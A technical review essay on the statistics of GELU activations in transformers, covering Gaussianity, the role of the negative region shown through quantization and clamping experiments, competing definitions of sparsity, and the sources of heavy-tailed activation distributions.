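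Before applying GELU, Spark Transformer subtracts the threshold from each pre-activation and sets any negative result to zero, so GELU never receives a negative input. Pre-activations below the threshold affect the output only through the mean and standard deviation, so training puts little pressure on them to develop any structure, much as with ReLU. Spark Transformer's pre-activations are near-Gaussian, but we can't assume the same of BERT or GPT-2, which don't have this cutoff.

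### Residual coordinates are something else

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports near-Gaussian "neuronal activations" in GPT-2 and describes this as similar to the finding of Gurnee and colleagues. Its averages over neurons for five labelled datasets include skewness values within 0.01 of zero and kurtosis values between 3.0 and 3.9. However, the paper uses "neuron" to mean one component of the hidden state vector that a whole layer produces. In GPT-2 Small, this is one of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. GELU is never applied to these coordinates, so the figures do not describe GELU neurons, either before or after the nonlinearity.

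Haider and colleagues calculate the distributions separately for each category of text, such as sports news or business news, and mostly for the next-to-last layer. Combining the categories could produce a distribution with several humps even if the distribution for each category is Gaussian. The average skewness across neurons is weak evidence of symmetry, because neurons with long left tails can cancel neurons with long right tails.

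Their test for individual neurons is also lenient about rare extremes. A distribution counts as practically normal if, after standardizing, its cumulative distribution function stays within 0.1 of a Gaussian's. Between 94% and 100% of the GPT-2 coordinates pass. The earlier example of a neuron that jumps by 8 units on 1% of tokens would also pass, because its largest difference is 0.07, despite an excess kurtosis of 14.

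The residual stream can be close to Gaussian even when the neighboring hidden units are not. In the first layer of Zhou and Bordelon's trained model, the median excess kurtosis was 138 for the activations, −0.04 for the MLP layer's output, and −0.12 for the residual stream after the layer. As in the untrained model, the layer's output can look Gaussian no matter how extreme the activations are. Their theory predicts a Gaussian residual stream for very large networks trained with Muon, but not in general for those trained with Adam.

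### Which results conflict?

The near-Gaussian neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are compatible with the heavy tail that Zhou and Bordelon found in their first layer, because the first result describes each neuron's distribution over tokens and the second describes the distribution across neurons. Suppose every neuron in a layer is exactly Gaussian over tokens with a mean of zero, and 1% of the neurons have ten times the standard deviation of the others. The excess kurtosis across the layer at any one token would then be about 73. Giving some of the neurons a high mean would be enough to produce the strong positive skewness as well.

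Whether individual neurons depart from a Gaussian depends on whether the same ones are extreme at every token. If the same 18 neurons are always far above the others, each can be Gaussian around its own high mean. If a different 18 are extreme each time, many neurons must have long tails over tokens, and the first layer would be an exception to the general pattern that Gurnee and colleagues describe. Their results make an exception plausible, since the neurons that respond to single words are mostly in the first two layers. Computing the kurtosis of each neuron's pre-activations over many tokens in Zhou and Bordelon's model would show which case holds there.

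The results for Spark Transformer and for the first layer of Zhou and Bordelon's model conflict. Both describe all the neurons at one token, and a share of active neurons near 8% is hard to reconcile with an excess kurtosis above 29 and such a strong skew. Differences in architecture and training, especially the cutoff before GELU, are the most likely reasons, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. The conflict is much smaller outside the first layer, because an excess kurtosis of 0.51 would hardly change the share of active neurons.

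Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, as they did from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, while Kong and colleagues find larger departures from a Gaussian in larger Pythia models. Both could be true, because a neuron can be far from Gaussian without recurring across seeds. The evidence that universal neurons become rarer with size is weak, since Pythia-160M is the same size as GPT-2 Small but has less than a third of its share of universal neurons.

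It is also unclear how the two groups of unusual neurons are related. Universal neurons have distinctively long positive tails, while the Wasserstein neurons plotted from Pythia have distinctive humps below zero. Some neurons could have both. Gurnee and colleagues' data on Pythia-160M would allow a direct comparison, but neither paper reports how many neurons belong to both groups.

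## Does the small negative region carry information?

ReLU maps all negative pre-activations to zero, which removes the differences between them. GELU preserves some of these differences, but maps negative pre-activations to outputs between about −0.17 and 0. Its positive outputs can reach 40 in some layers of vision transformers, so the negative outputs could be unimportant even if most activations are negative.

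### How full is the band?

Much of the direct evidence comes from work on quantization, which stores a network's numbers in a few bits each to save memory and time. An 8-bit format has 256 levels and a 4-bit format has 16. A uniform quantizer spaces its levels evenly, so a single activation of 40 makes the steps wide for all the other activations. Engineers who quantize GELU layers therefore have a practical reason to plot the outputs.

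*QUARK* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) plots the negative GELU outputs in the sixth layer of DeiT-T, a small vision transformer. They have a mean of about −0.1 and a variance below 0.01. The variance adds little information, because no distribution between GELU's minimum of about −0.17 and 0 can have a variance above 0.0072. But if the mean is exactly −0.1, at least 56% of the negative outputs must lie below −0.01, because none can be lower than the minimum. For comparison, a GELU neuron's negative outputs average −0.117 if its pre-activations follow N(0, 1) and −0.061 if they follow N(−2, 1). The typical negative output in this layer is therefore well inside the dip.

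QUARK's design may exaggerate this. To simplify the hardware, it replaces GELU with ReLU for pre-activations beyond ±2.4, so those below −2.4 become exact zeros. The plot shows the outputs after that change. If the mean of −0.1 leaves out these zeros, the negative outputs of the original GELU would have a mean closer to zero.

The mean also doesn't determine how many outputs are negative. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *AdaLog* that the majority of GELU outputs in vision transformers lie between −0.17 and 0, and they show histograms from two layers of ViT-Base. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise describe dense negative outputs and sparse positive ones in *APHQ-ViT*. A majority could be anything from just over half to nearly all, but it is still more than the half one would expect from an untrained network with random weights.

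An earlier method, PTQ4ViT, handled the imbalance by giving negative and positive outputs separate step sizes. This preserves differences within the negative band, but Wu and colleagues object in APHQ-ViT that it needs specialized hardware. AdaLog shifts the band instead, and APHQ-ViT removes it.

### The part a bias can absorb

An activation can be far from zero without carrying any information. If a neuron's activation were −0.17 on every token, the neuron would add the same vector to the residual stream each time. Deleting the neuron and adding that vector to the layer's output bias would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

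The same reasoning applies to the average activation of any neuron. Let neuron i have activation aᵢ, average activation μᵢ over many tokens, and output weights vᵢ, and let c be the layer's output bias. The layer's output is

c + Σ aᵢvᵢ = (c + Σ μᵢvᵢ) + Σ (aᵢ − μᵢ)vᵢ

The part in the first brackets is the same at every token, so a bias can supply it. Only the second sum varies with the input and can carry information about it.

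AdaLog uses a similar rearrangement. It stores the logarithm of each activation, so it can't handle negative numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore add 0.17 to every GELU output and correct the bias:

c + Σ aᵢvᵢ = (c − 0.17 Σ vᵢ) + Σ (aᵢ + 0.17)vᵢ

Adding 0.17 to the activations and correcting the bias to compensate leaves the layer's output exactly unchanged. The shifted activations are always positive because GELU's minimum is −0.16997. Rounding the output weights could stop the two 0.17 terms from cancelling, so Wu and colleagues compute the bias correction from the rounded weights, which leaves only the error from the quantization itself.

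Any GELU layer is therefore equivalent to a layer with no negative activations. But the shifted layer does not resemble a ReLU layer, because a neuron that is firmly off now has an activation of 0.17 instead of nearly zero.

Setting the negative activations to zero is a different operation, because it also removes their variation. To see how much a bias could repair, take the negative part of an activation, which equals a when a is negative and zero otherwise. For the two Gaussian neurons from earlier, numerical integration gives:

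| Negative part of the activation | z from N(0, 1) | z from N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.058 | −0.060 |
| Root mean square | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| Standard deviation | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| Variance, relative to the variance of the whole activation | 1.3% | 42% |

The root mean square is the typical error from setting negative activations to zero. Adjusting the bias to account for the mean reduces this error to the standard deviation, cutting the squared error by 42% for the first neuron and 52% for the second. Across 3,072 neurons like the first, the remaining error vector would have a typical length of 0.068 × √3072 ≈ 3.8.

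The remaining errors are about the same size for the two neurons, but their relative importance is much greater for the second. The first neuron is positive half the time, and its positive activations vary so much that the variation below zero is small by comparison. The second is positive on 2.3% of tokens, and the variance of its negative part is 42% of its total variance. If the negative region carries information, we should expect it to matter most, relative to the rest of the signal, in neurons that are usually off.

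### GELU folds its input

GELU maps pre-activations of −0.25 and −1.5 to about the same output, −0.10, so a later layer can't use the neuron's activation alone to distinguish them. It can distinguish either one from −7, which GELU maps to almost exactly zero.

A strongly negative pre-activation therefore has little effect on the rest of the network, and the tokens with the lowest pre-activations are often those where the neuron has no effect. The negative region mainly distinguishes pre-activations in the dip from those near zero or far below the dip.

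A neuron in Pythia 1.4B shows how this could be useful. Kong and colleagues sampled 1,000 random pairs of tokens for neuron 5176 in the second MLP layer, looking for pairs with similar input vectors but very different pre-activations. Most of the ten pairs that the neuron separated most strongly involved function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, so neither token turned the neuron on.

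A ReLU neuron would have output zero for both tokens in each of those eight pairs. Kong and colleagues chose the pairs by their pre-activations, so GELU could also have given both tokens nearly the same output, as it does for inputs of −0.25 and −1.5. They report that the outputs still differed appreciably, because GELU moved the lower value close to zero and left the other clearly negative. For example, pre-activations of −4 and −1 would give outputs of about −0.0001 and −0.16.

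Several other neurons in the same layer also separate recognizable groups of tokens. One separates "and" from other tokens, another separates punctuation, and a third separates numbers.

To see how common the pattern is, Kong and colleagues took the 5% of neurons in each layer of Pythia 1.4B that separate similar inputs the most. For each neuron, they examined the 100 pairs of inputs it separated most, out of 1,000. Both pre-activations were negative in at least 30% of these pairs in every layer except the first, and the share was highest in the second layer. Pairs with two positive values were comparatively rare. In the second layer, pairs with two negative values were rare at the start of training but quickly became common, while pairs with two positive values did not become common. GELU's shape alone would not produce this change, because the function stayed the same throughout training.

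These results show that differences between inputs reach the negative region. Finding out whether later layers depend on these differences requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model.

### Coarse rounding in BERT

Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) provided an early test in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, when they tried to run BERT with 8-bit numbers. They fine-tuned BERT Large to answer questions about short passages and measured F1, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

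| Version of BERT Large | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 91.01 |
| 8-bit weights only | 90.94 |
| 8-bit weights and activations, range set by the largest value | 85.92 |
| The same, with GELU outputs clipped at 10 | 90.66 |

Rounding the weights barely lowered the score, but rounding the activations as well lowered it by 5.09 points. Clipping GELU's outputs at 10 recovered 4.74 of those points.

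Wu and colleagues explain the recovery partly by what happens to negative outputs. Their 8-bit format has 127 levels on each side of zero. With a range of −50 to 50, the levels are 0.39 apart, so every value within 0.197 of zero rounds to zero, including all of GELU's negative outputs. With a range of −10 to 10, the levels are 0.079 apart, and two of them fall within the negative region. The range of 50 is illustrative and was not measured in BERT's layers. By the same arithmetic, a layer would lose all its negative outputs only if its largest activation were above about 43.

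The experiment is weaker evidence that the negative region carries information than it first appears, because clipping made the steps finer for positive values too. In the illustration, without clipping, positive activations below 0.197 also round to zero, and larger ones have errors of up to 0.197. We can't tell from the F1 score which improvement mattered. A cleaner test would keep the fine steps and set only the negative outputs to zero.

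The result does show that, in BERT, precision near zero can matter more than the exact size of GELU outputs above 10. But clipping large activations can still hurt performance. When Wu and colleagues set the range for every quantized activation in the model to cover only the smallest 99.9% of values by magnitude, F1 fell to 26.18.

### Replacing GELU with ReLU

A more direct way to test whether a network needs negative activations is to remove them everywhere and let the weights adjust. In APHQ-ViT, Wu and colleagues do this to make vision transformers easier to quantize. For each MLP layer, they:

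1. Run 1,024 unlabelled images through the original model and record the layer's inputs and outputs.
2. Replace GELU with ReLU.
3. Train the layer's weights to reproduce the original outputs, giving more weight to errors that would have a larger effect on the model's final output.
4. During this training, also penalize the error that remains when positive activations are clipped at their 99th percentile, which discourages the layer from relying on extreme values.

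They then measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, without quantizing the models:

| Model | With GELU | With ReLU, after refitting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.39% | 80.90% | −0.49 |
| ViT-B | 84.54% | 84.84% | +0.30 |
| DeiT-T | 72.21% | 71.07% | −1.14 |
| DeiT-S | 79.85% | 79.38% | −0.47 |
| Swin-S | 83.23% | 83.12% | −0.11 |

Accuracy falls by 0.38 percentage points on average, and some of that drop may come from the penalty on large activations. The refit used 1,024 images, compared with about 1.28 million in ImageNet's training set, so more data might shrink the drop further. These vision transformers can classify images about as well without negative activations.

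The Gaussian examples help explain why so little is lost. We can approximate a GELU neuron by a ReLU neuron with the same pre-activation and the best scale and bias for its output. This approximation explains 99.3% of the GELU neuron's variance if the pre-activations follow N(0, 1), but only 59% if they follow N(−2, 1). The unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 0.05 in both cases, which is small compared with the activations of strongly active neurons. Refitting the whole layer can do better because it also changes the input weights, and one neuron can compensate for another.

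Removing the negative region can even help when few bits are available. In a 3-bit version, where each activation has only eight levels, the ReLU step raised accuracy for all five models, by 0.26 to 4.06 points. *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same step because negative outputs use up levels that could represent positive ones more precisely. Its complete 4-bit method scores 83.22% on ViT-B and 67.37% on DeiT-T, which is 1.3 and 4.8 points below the original models. Those losses include the effect of rounding all the weights and activations, so they don't isolate the effect of replacing GELU.

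### Clamping a few neurons

Kong and colleagues tested the opposite case, changing very few neurons and leaving the weights alone. They clamped the Wasserstein neurons, the 1% in each layer whose distributions are furthest from a Gaussian, by setting their negative pre-activations to zero. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which are gated models that use SiLU instead of GELU.

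They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual next token. Clamping the top 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, while doubling it in Qwen required clamping 5%. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

A model with higher perplexity might do worse on every test, so Kong and colleagues added a second control. They clamped more and more of the neurons closest to a Gaussian until perplexity rose as much as it did with 1% of Wasserstein neurons. This took about 35% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. For the tests below, they used 40% in Llama.

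They compared all versions on two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE. Each consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50% on average. BLiMP covers a wide range of grammar, while TSE focuses on a few dependencies, such as agreement between subject and verb. The last row for each model shows the average score on eight tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, calculated from their published scores.

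| Model | Test | Original | 1% Wasserstein | Matched perplexity | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
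| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, clamping 1% of the neurons reduced TSE accuracy by about 30 points, almost to chance. The matched control barely affected grammar and did more damage on the other tests, so clamping doesn't just make the models worse at everything.

The pattern in Qwen is much weaker. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons lowered the TSE score by 6.2 points, but the matched control also lowered it by 2.4. On BLiMP, the two differed by only 0.7 points. On the other tests, clamping the Wasserstein neurons did slightly more damage on average than the control. The link to grammar is therefore strong in the other two models but modest in Qwen.

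In Llama, the extra errors relative to the matched control fell mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, which are similar to the tokens that neuron 5176 separates in Pythia. Early layers were the most sensitive.

### Is it the variation or the mean?

Clamping negative activations to zero erases the differences between them and changes the neuron's average contribution, which a bias could have restored. Kong and colleagues do not separate these effects. One could separate them by replacing each neuron's negative activations with their average instead of with zero. If grammar still collapsed, the loss of the differences between negative values would be responsible. If most of the damage disappeared, the later layers would have depended mainly on a constant that clamping removed.

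The random control doesn't show whether the errors come from losing the variation in the negative values or only their average, because a Wasserstein neuron's average contribution could be larger or more important than a random neuron's. The errors are concentrated on function words, which makes the variation a plausible explanation, but removing a constant can also affect some tokens more than others.

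Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of the negative activations in the top 2% of neurons. Perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277, more than when they removed those neurons' positive activations. They take this as evidence that the sign itself matters, since the magnitudes stayed the same. But reversing an activation of −0.1 changes it by 0.2, twice as much as setting it to zero and in the same direction, so some additional damage would be expected anyway. Still, such a large increase is hard to reconcile with the negative values not mattering.

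Setting these neurons' positive activations to zero raised perplexity more than setting their negative ones to zero. Replacing SiLU with ReLU only for positive inputs changed very little.

### How much of this applies to GELU?

The SiLU results probably overstate the effect clamping would have in GPT-2 or BERT. SiLU's minimum is about −0.28, compared with −0.17 for GELU, and a gated MLP multiplies SiLU's output by a second number that has no fixed limit. A negative gate value can therefore contribute a lot to the layer's output.

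Kong and colleagues ran one clamping experiment on a plain GELU model, Pythia 1.4B. They clamped 5% of neurons per layer instead of 1% and repeated the test at checkpoints throughout training. As the selected neurons' pre-activations moved further from a Gaussian, clamping caused more errors on both BLiMP and TSE. The two controls showed little or no such trend. The experiment is the most direct evidence that a trained GELU language model depends on negative activations. However, the paper reports the result as a plotted correlation without a table of scores, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with Llama's.

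The method may also produce part of the correlation. If a neuron develops more structure below zero, clamping removes more of its signal, whether or not that signal has a special role in grammar. Kong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with a correlation they found across Llama's layers. This objection casts doubt on the explanation of the trend, but not on the damage that clamping causes.

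### Refitting and clamping

The success of ReLU replacement in vision transformers is consistent with the damage from clamping in language models, because replacement refits the weights while clamping leaves them unchanged. Training adapts later layers to the values each neuron produces, including small negative ones. Removing those values without adjusting anything else can therefore do harm, even if a nearby set of weights could do the same job without them. OPT, a language model trained with ReLU from the start, also shows that language modelling doesn't require negative activations.

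The two kinds of experiment also used different measures. ImageNet accuracy is an average over many kinds of image, so it can hide a large loss in one narrow ability. In Mistral, clamping reduced the average of the eight other tests by about one point while TSE fell by 30. A refitted vision transformer could have a similar weakness that doesn't show in its overall accuracy.

Two experiments would make the comparison more direct. One would replace GELU with ReLU in a vision transformer without refitting, to see how much the original weights depend on the negative region. The other would refit Pythia with ReLU and run the grammar tests again. If the scores recovered, negative activations would be one of several ways to represent the same distinctions. An explanation of the original Pythia would still have to include its negative activations, because the refitted model would have different weights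 and might compute its answers differently.

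## How is magnitude divided between many small activations and a few large ones?

Counting nonzero activations measures how sparse a ReLU layer is, but in a GELU layer nearly all activations are nonzero. Researchers still describe some GELU layers as sparse, but they use different definitions, and the same layer can be very sparse under one and not sparse at all under another.

### Four definitions

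The sparsity of a layer at one token can mean:

1. the share of activations that are exactly zero;
2. the share of activations closer to zero than a fixed threshold, such as 0.1;
3. the share of neurons left over after picking the fewest that together hold, say, 90% of the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared activations;
4. the share of neurons one can switch off while keeping the error in the layer's output, or in the model's loss or test scores, below some limit.

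Take an invented layer of ten neurons with the activations 4.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, −0.16, −0.16, −0.15, −0.12, −0.05 and −0.004.

| A neuron counts as off if its activation is | Neurons off | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| exactly zero | 0 | 0% |
| within 0.1 of zero | 2 | 20% |
| within 0.25 of zero | 7 | 70% |
| not needed to reach 90% of the squared norm | 9 | 90% |

The neuron at 4.0 contributes 16 of the total squared norm of 17.2, so it alone is enough to reach 90%. The fixed threshold gives unstable results because GELU's negative outputs all fall in a narrow range. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.25 moves it past the magnitude of GELU's minimum, so four negative activations stop counting as active at once, along with the one at 0.2.

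It also matters whether the threshold applies to an activation's absolute value or its signed value. If a neuron counts as off whenever its activation is below 0.1, all six negative activations count as off, whatever their size. *Sparsing Law* (2024) rejects this rule for functions such as SiLU because discarding sizeable negative outputs can harm performance.

The fourth definition depends on the output weights as well as the activations. Suppose the ten output weight vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular. Switching off every neuron except the one with the largest activation then changes the layer's output by 27% of its length, even though that neuron accounts for 93% of the activations' squared norm. If that neuron's output weight vector were a tenth as long, the change would be 94%.

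The scale of a ReLU neuron's activations is arbitrary. Multiplying its input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 doesn't change what the layer computes or how many activations are exactly zero, but it can greatly change the neuron's share of the squared norm. The same rescaling would change what a GELU layer computes, because GELU's dip below zero has a fixed depth. The scale of a GELU neuron's pre-activations also strongly affects how sparse its activations look.

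### The ReLU reference point

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You et al., 2023) reports the share of activations that were nonzero in two transformers with ReLU MLPs. The average was 3.0% in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Both have 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, so on average about 92 neurons per layer were active for each token in T5 and 194 for each patch in ViT. About half of T5's activations were nonzero at the start of training, as expected with random weights. By the end, the share ranged from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers.

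The original ViT uses GELU, but Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so they could measure sparsity by counting nonzero entries. Accuracy on ImageNet-21k, a large image-classification dataset, fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%. Their 6.3% figure therefore comes from a ViT trained with ReLU, and the pre-activations of the GELU version could be distributed differently.

Larger models had a lower share of nonzero activations. Widening the layers lowered this share but raised the number of active neurons, so the two measures can move in opposite directions even when activations can be exactly zero.

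This sparsity is weak evidence that a network has found sparse structure in its data. When Li and colleagues gave every training image a random label, activations were still sparse, with fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer active. They suspect that training itself produces the sparsity, and show in a simplified model that the first gradient steps tend to reduce the activations.

A GELU layer whose pre-activations are positive about as rarely as T5's could look sparse or dense, depending on their scale. Numerical integration for two Gaussian cases gives:

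| Pre-activations | Positive | GELU output within 0.1 of zero | Squared norm held by positive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(−2, 1) | 2.3% | 72% | 36% |
| N(−6, 9) | 2.3% | 94% | 98% |

The distribution in the second row is the one in the first row stretched by a factor of three. With ReLU, the positive activations would account for all of the squared norm in both rows. With GELU and N(−2, 1), the negative activations account for most of it because they outnumber the positive ones by more than forty to one. In the stretched version, most negative pre-activations lie far below the dip, so the layer behaves much like a ReLU layer.

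### Thresholds in GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) studies the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It counts a neuron as active if the absolute value of its activation exceeds 0.1, so a neuron in GELU's negative dip can count as active. Balogh repeated part of the analysis with six thresholds between 0.01 and 1.0 and found that certain neurons were active together at all of them. But the appendix with this comparison doesn't give the share of neurons active at each threshold, so we can't use it to determine how sparse the layer is.

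Neuron 2123 shows how much the threshold matters. Its activation is more than 0.1 from zero on 70.9% of tokens but above 1.0 on only 11.3%. The distribution has a large hump near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5, with few values between them. A threshold of 1.0 separates the two humps, while a threshold of 0.1 counts most of the larger one as active. No single threshold is likely to separate the activations of all 3,072 neurons this well.

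Balogh also lists a control with random weights, in which the corresponding rate is about 64%, compared with 11.3% in the trained model. The two rates probably use different thresholds, 0.1 for the control and 1.0 for the trained model. GPT-2's usual initial weights give pre-activations a standard deviation of about 0.55, so about 70% of the activations should be more than 0.1 from zero and only about 2% above 1.0. At the 0.1 threshold, the trained neuron's rate is 70.9%, which is close to the control's, so the apparent effect of training nearly disappears.

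### Skipping neurons in GPT-2

Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, tested whether GPT-2 can do without its small activations. They wanted to save computation by running only part of each MLP layer at each token. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the layer's neurons into equally large groups, called experts, so that neurons with similar input weights are together.
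2. Train a small network, called a router, to predict the length of each expert's output from the layer's input.
3. At each token, run only the experts whose predicted length is at least a chosen fraction of the largest one.

They compared GPT-2 with GELU and with ReLU, each with and without extra training for sparsity. The extra training penalizes the ratio (Σ|a|)² / Σa², which is a soft count of active neurons. If k activations are equally large and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. For the ten invented activations, it is 2.2. In the GELU model, they computed the penalty from the part of each pre-activation above −10. This pushes the pre-activations of inactive neurons past GELU's dip, to where its output is practically zero.

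Without the extra training, the GELU model's performance collapsed when experts were skipped, but with it the model did about as well as the sparsified ReLU model. The extra training also helped the ReLU model, but much less. The results are curves of loss against computation, so they don't directly show what share of neurons either model needs.

The collapse suggests that ordinary GPT-2 activations are not sparse enough to treat like ReLU activations. It doesn't show that every activation matters, because the method removes whole groups of neurons. If 128 neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and their output vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the group contributes as much as a single activation of 1.13. The router may also have predicted the outputs of the GELU experts less accurately.

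Fine-tuning GPT-2 in these experiments took about a billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in pretraining. A GELU model can therefore become sparse with relatively little extra training, so its many small activations are probably not essential to what it can do.

### How many neurons can larger models do without?

Most measurements of tolerable sparsity come from gated models, which multiply the nonlinearity's output by a second factor. They can't replace measurements of GPT-2 or BERT, but they show how the error-based definition works in practice.

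Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, measured the length of each neuron's output vector in LLaMA-2 7B, a gated model with SiLU. Most outputs were short and a few were long. They then removed the shortest outputs at each token and defined the error as the length of the removed outputs' sum divided by the length of the layer's full output. Removing about 70% of the neurons gave an error of 0.2 and lowered the average test score by about 1%. Removing 95% lowered the score by more than 5%.

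A Gaussian vector is a useful comparison for the 70%, because many of its entries are small even though it isn't sparse in any usual sense. If the neurons' outputs were perpendicular and their signed lengths followed a Gaussian centred on zero, one could drop 42% of them at the same error of 0.2. LLaMA's outputs are therefore clearly more concentrated than Gaussian ones, but more than half of the 70% would be expected without any special sparsity.

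Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, compared Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5. For a given vector inside the MLP, they kept the fewest entries whose absolute values add up to a share p of the total and set the others to zero. Small values count for more in this total than in a sum of squares. In the invented layer, it takes five neurons to reach 90% of the sum of absolute values but only one to reach 90% of the squared norm.

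They then lower p until the average score on a set of language tasks falls to 99% of the original, and call the share of zeros at that point the critical sparsity. Critical sparsity tends to increase with model size, as Li and colleagues found for exact zeros. It also varies considerably between tasks, so a figure for one benchmark may not hold for another.

Models tolerated the most zeros in the product of the two factors, the hidden vector that the layer multiplies by its output weights. They tolerated about as many zeros in the output of the nonlinearity alone as in the layer's input, except perhaps in the case of the largest models. The MLP has not yet applied an activation function to its input, so a model's tolerance for dropping small values is not evidence that GELU or SiLU has made those values sparse.

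Zhang and colleagues describe LLaMA as sparsely activated, while You and colleagues write that natural sparsity is largely absent from gated models without ReLU, including LLaMA and Gemma. These results suggest that the two descriptions may conflict less than they appear to, because a layer that needs 30% of its neurons is sparse compared with a Gaussian vector but dense compared with T5, where about 3% are active. The comparison with T5 also mixes definitions of sparsity, since Zhang and colleagues found that ReLU models are even sparser if one also discards negligibly small nonzero outputs.

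Spark Transformer, which You and colleagues trained with only about 8% of its neurons active, nearly matches Gemma-2's test scores. Like the GPT-2 experiment, this result suggests that models with GELU activate many neurons at once because ordinary training doesn't limit how many are active, and that they could work with far fewer.

### How large are the largest activations?

In the first layer of Zhou and Bordelon's trained model, the activations at one token have a median skewness of 10.9 and a median excess kurtosis of 138.

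Kurtosis can be turned into a rough count of the neurons responsible for it. If k of a layer's n neurons deviate equally from the mean and the others don't deviate at all, the kurtosis is n/k, without subtracting 3. Dividing 3,072 by the kurtosis therefore gives an effective number of neurons that carry the variation:

| First layer | Excess kurtosis | Effective number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian activations, for comparison | 0 | 1,024 |
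| Before training | 3.09 | 504 |
| After 4,500 updates | 138 | 22 |

Training thus concentrated the variation in about 0.7% of the layer. But the effective number doesn't determine how much the remaining neurons contribute. It would also be about 22 if five or six neurons held half the variation and the other half were spread thinly over the rest of the layer. To know how the magnitude is divided, one would need to sort the activations and add up their squares. The other layers probably have lighter tails, since their pre-activations were much closer to Gaussian.

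In AdaLog, Wu and colleagues describe the GELU activations of vision transformers as following "power-law-like distributions". In a power-law tail, the share of values above x falls in proportion to 1/x^α for some fixed exponent α, so plotting that share against x on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. They base the description on histograms of two ViT-Base layers, which have similar shapes but very different ranges, and do not support it with a fitted curve.

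GELU produces part of this shape by itself. Near the minimum, where the curve is flat, the activation is approximately

a ≈ −0.17 + 0.216 · (z + 0.752)²

GELU is nearly flat around its minimum of about −0.17, so many different pre-activations give almost the same activation. If the density of the pre-activations is smooth and nonzero there, the density of the activations a rises towards the minimum in proportion to 1/√(a + 0.17). Adding 0.17 to every activation, as AdaLog does, turns this into a power law near zero. Exactly Gaussian pre-activations can therefore produce a histogram with a steep peak at small values and a long right tail. The cause of this shape does not matter for AdaLog, which aims to place its quantization levels more densely among the small values.

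The shape of the tail matters to anyone who reports moments. With a power-law tail and an exponent of 4 or less, the true kurtosis is infinite, and measured values tend to keep growing with sample size, whereas with Gaussian pre-activations they converge. Easy first checks would be to compute the kurtosis on samples of increasing size and to plot the largest activations on logarithmic axes.

### Where does the heavy tail come from?

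A histogram that pools all neurons and tokens can have a heavy tail for at least three reasons. Some neurons may respond strongly to rare features of the text. A few special tokens, such as the first in the sequence, may produce huge values. Or some neurons may simply work at a larger scale than others. The per-neuron and per-token statistics react differently to each:

| Source | Kurtosis of one neuron over tokens | Kurtosis over neurons at one token | What removes the tail |
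|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features | High | High, with different neurons extreme at different tokens | No simple correction |
| Special tokens | High in the affected neurons | High at the special tokens | Leaving those tokens out |
| Differences of scale | Unaffected | High at every token, with the same neurons extreme | Standardizing each neuron over tokens |

Rare features are the most interesting source for interpretability, and the single-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are good examples. The other two sources can produce equally high numbers even when no neuron has a recognizable meaning.

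**Special tokens.** *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few coordinates of the residual stream have enormous values that stay nearly constant through most of the network. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appear abruptly in layer 2 and last until layer 30. Using the beginning-of-text token, *House of Cards* (2024) traces such values to the hidden units of an MLP in an early layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also identifies the MLP as their main source, and reports values at the affected token that are hundreds or thousands of times those at other tokens.

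A single token like this can dominate a neuron's kurtosis. Suppose a neuron's activations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, except on the first token of every 1,024-token sequence, where the activation is 100. The excess kurtosis is then about 840, compared with zero when the first token is excluded.

Leaving out the first position doesn't always remove the massive values. In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* finds them at the first delimiter, such as a full stop, unless the text opens with the special beginning token. Anyone computing moments for such a model would have to look for the extreme tokens first, then report results with and without them.

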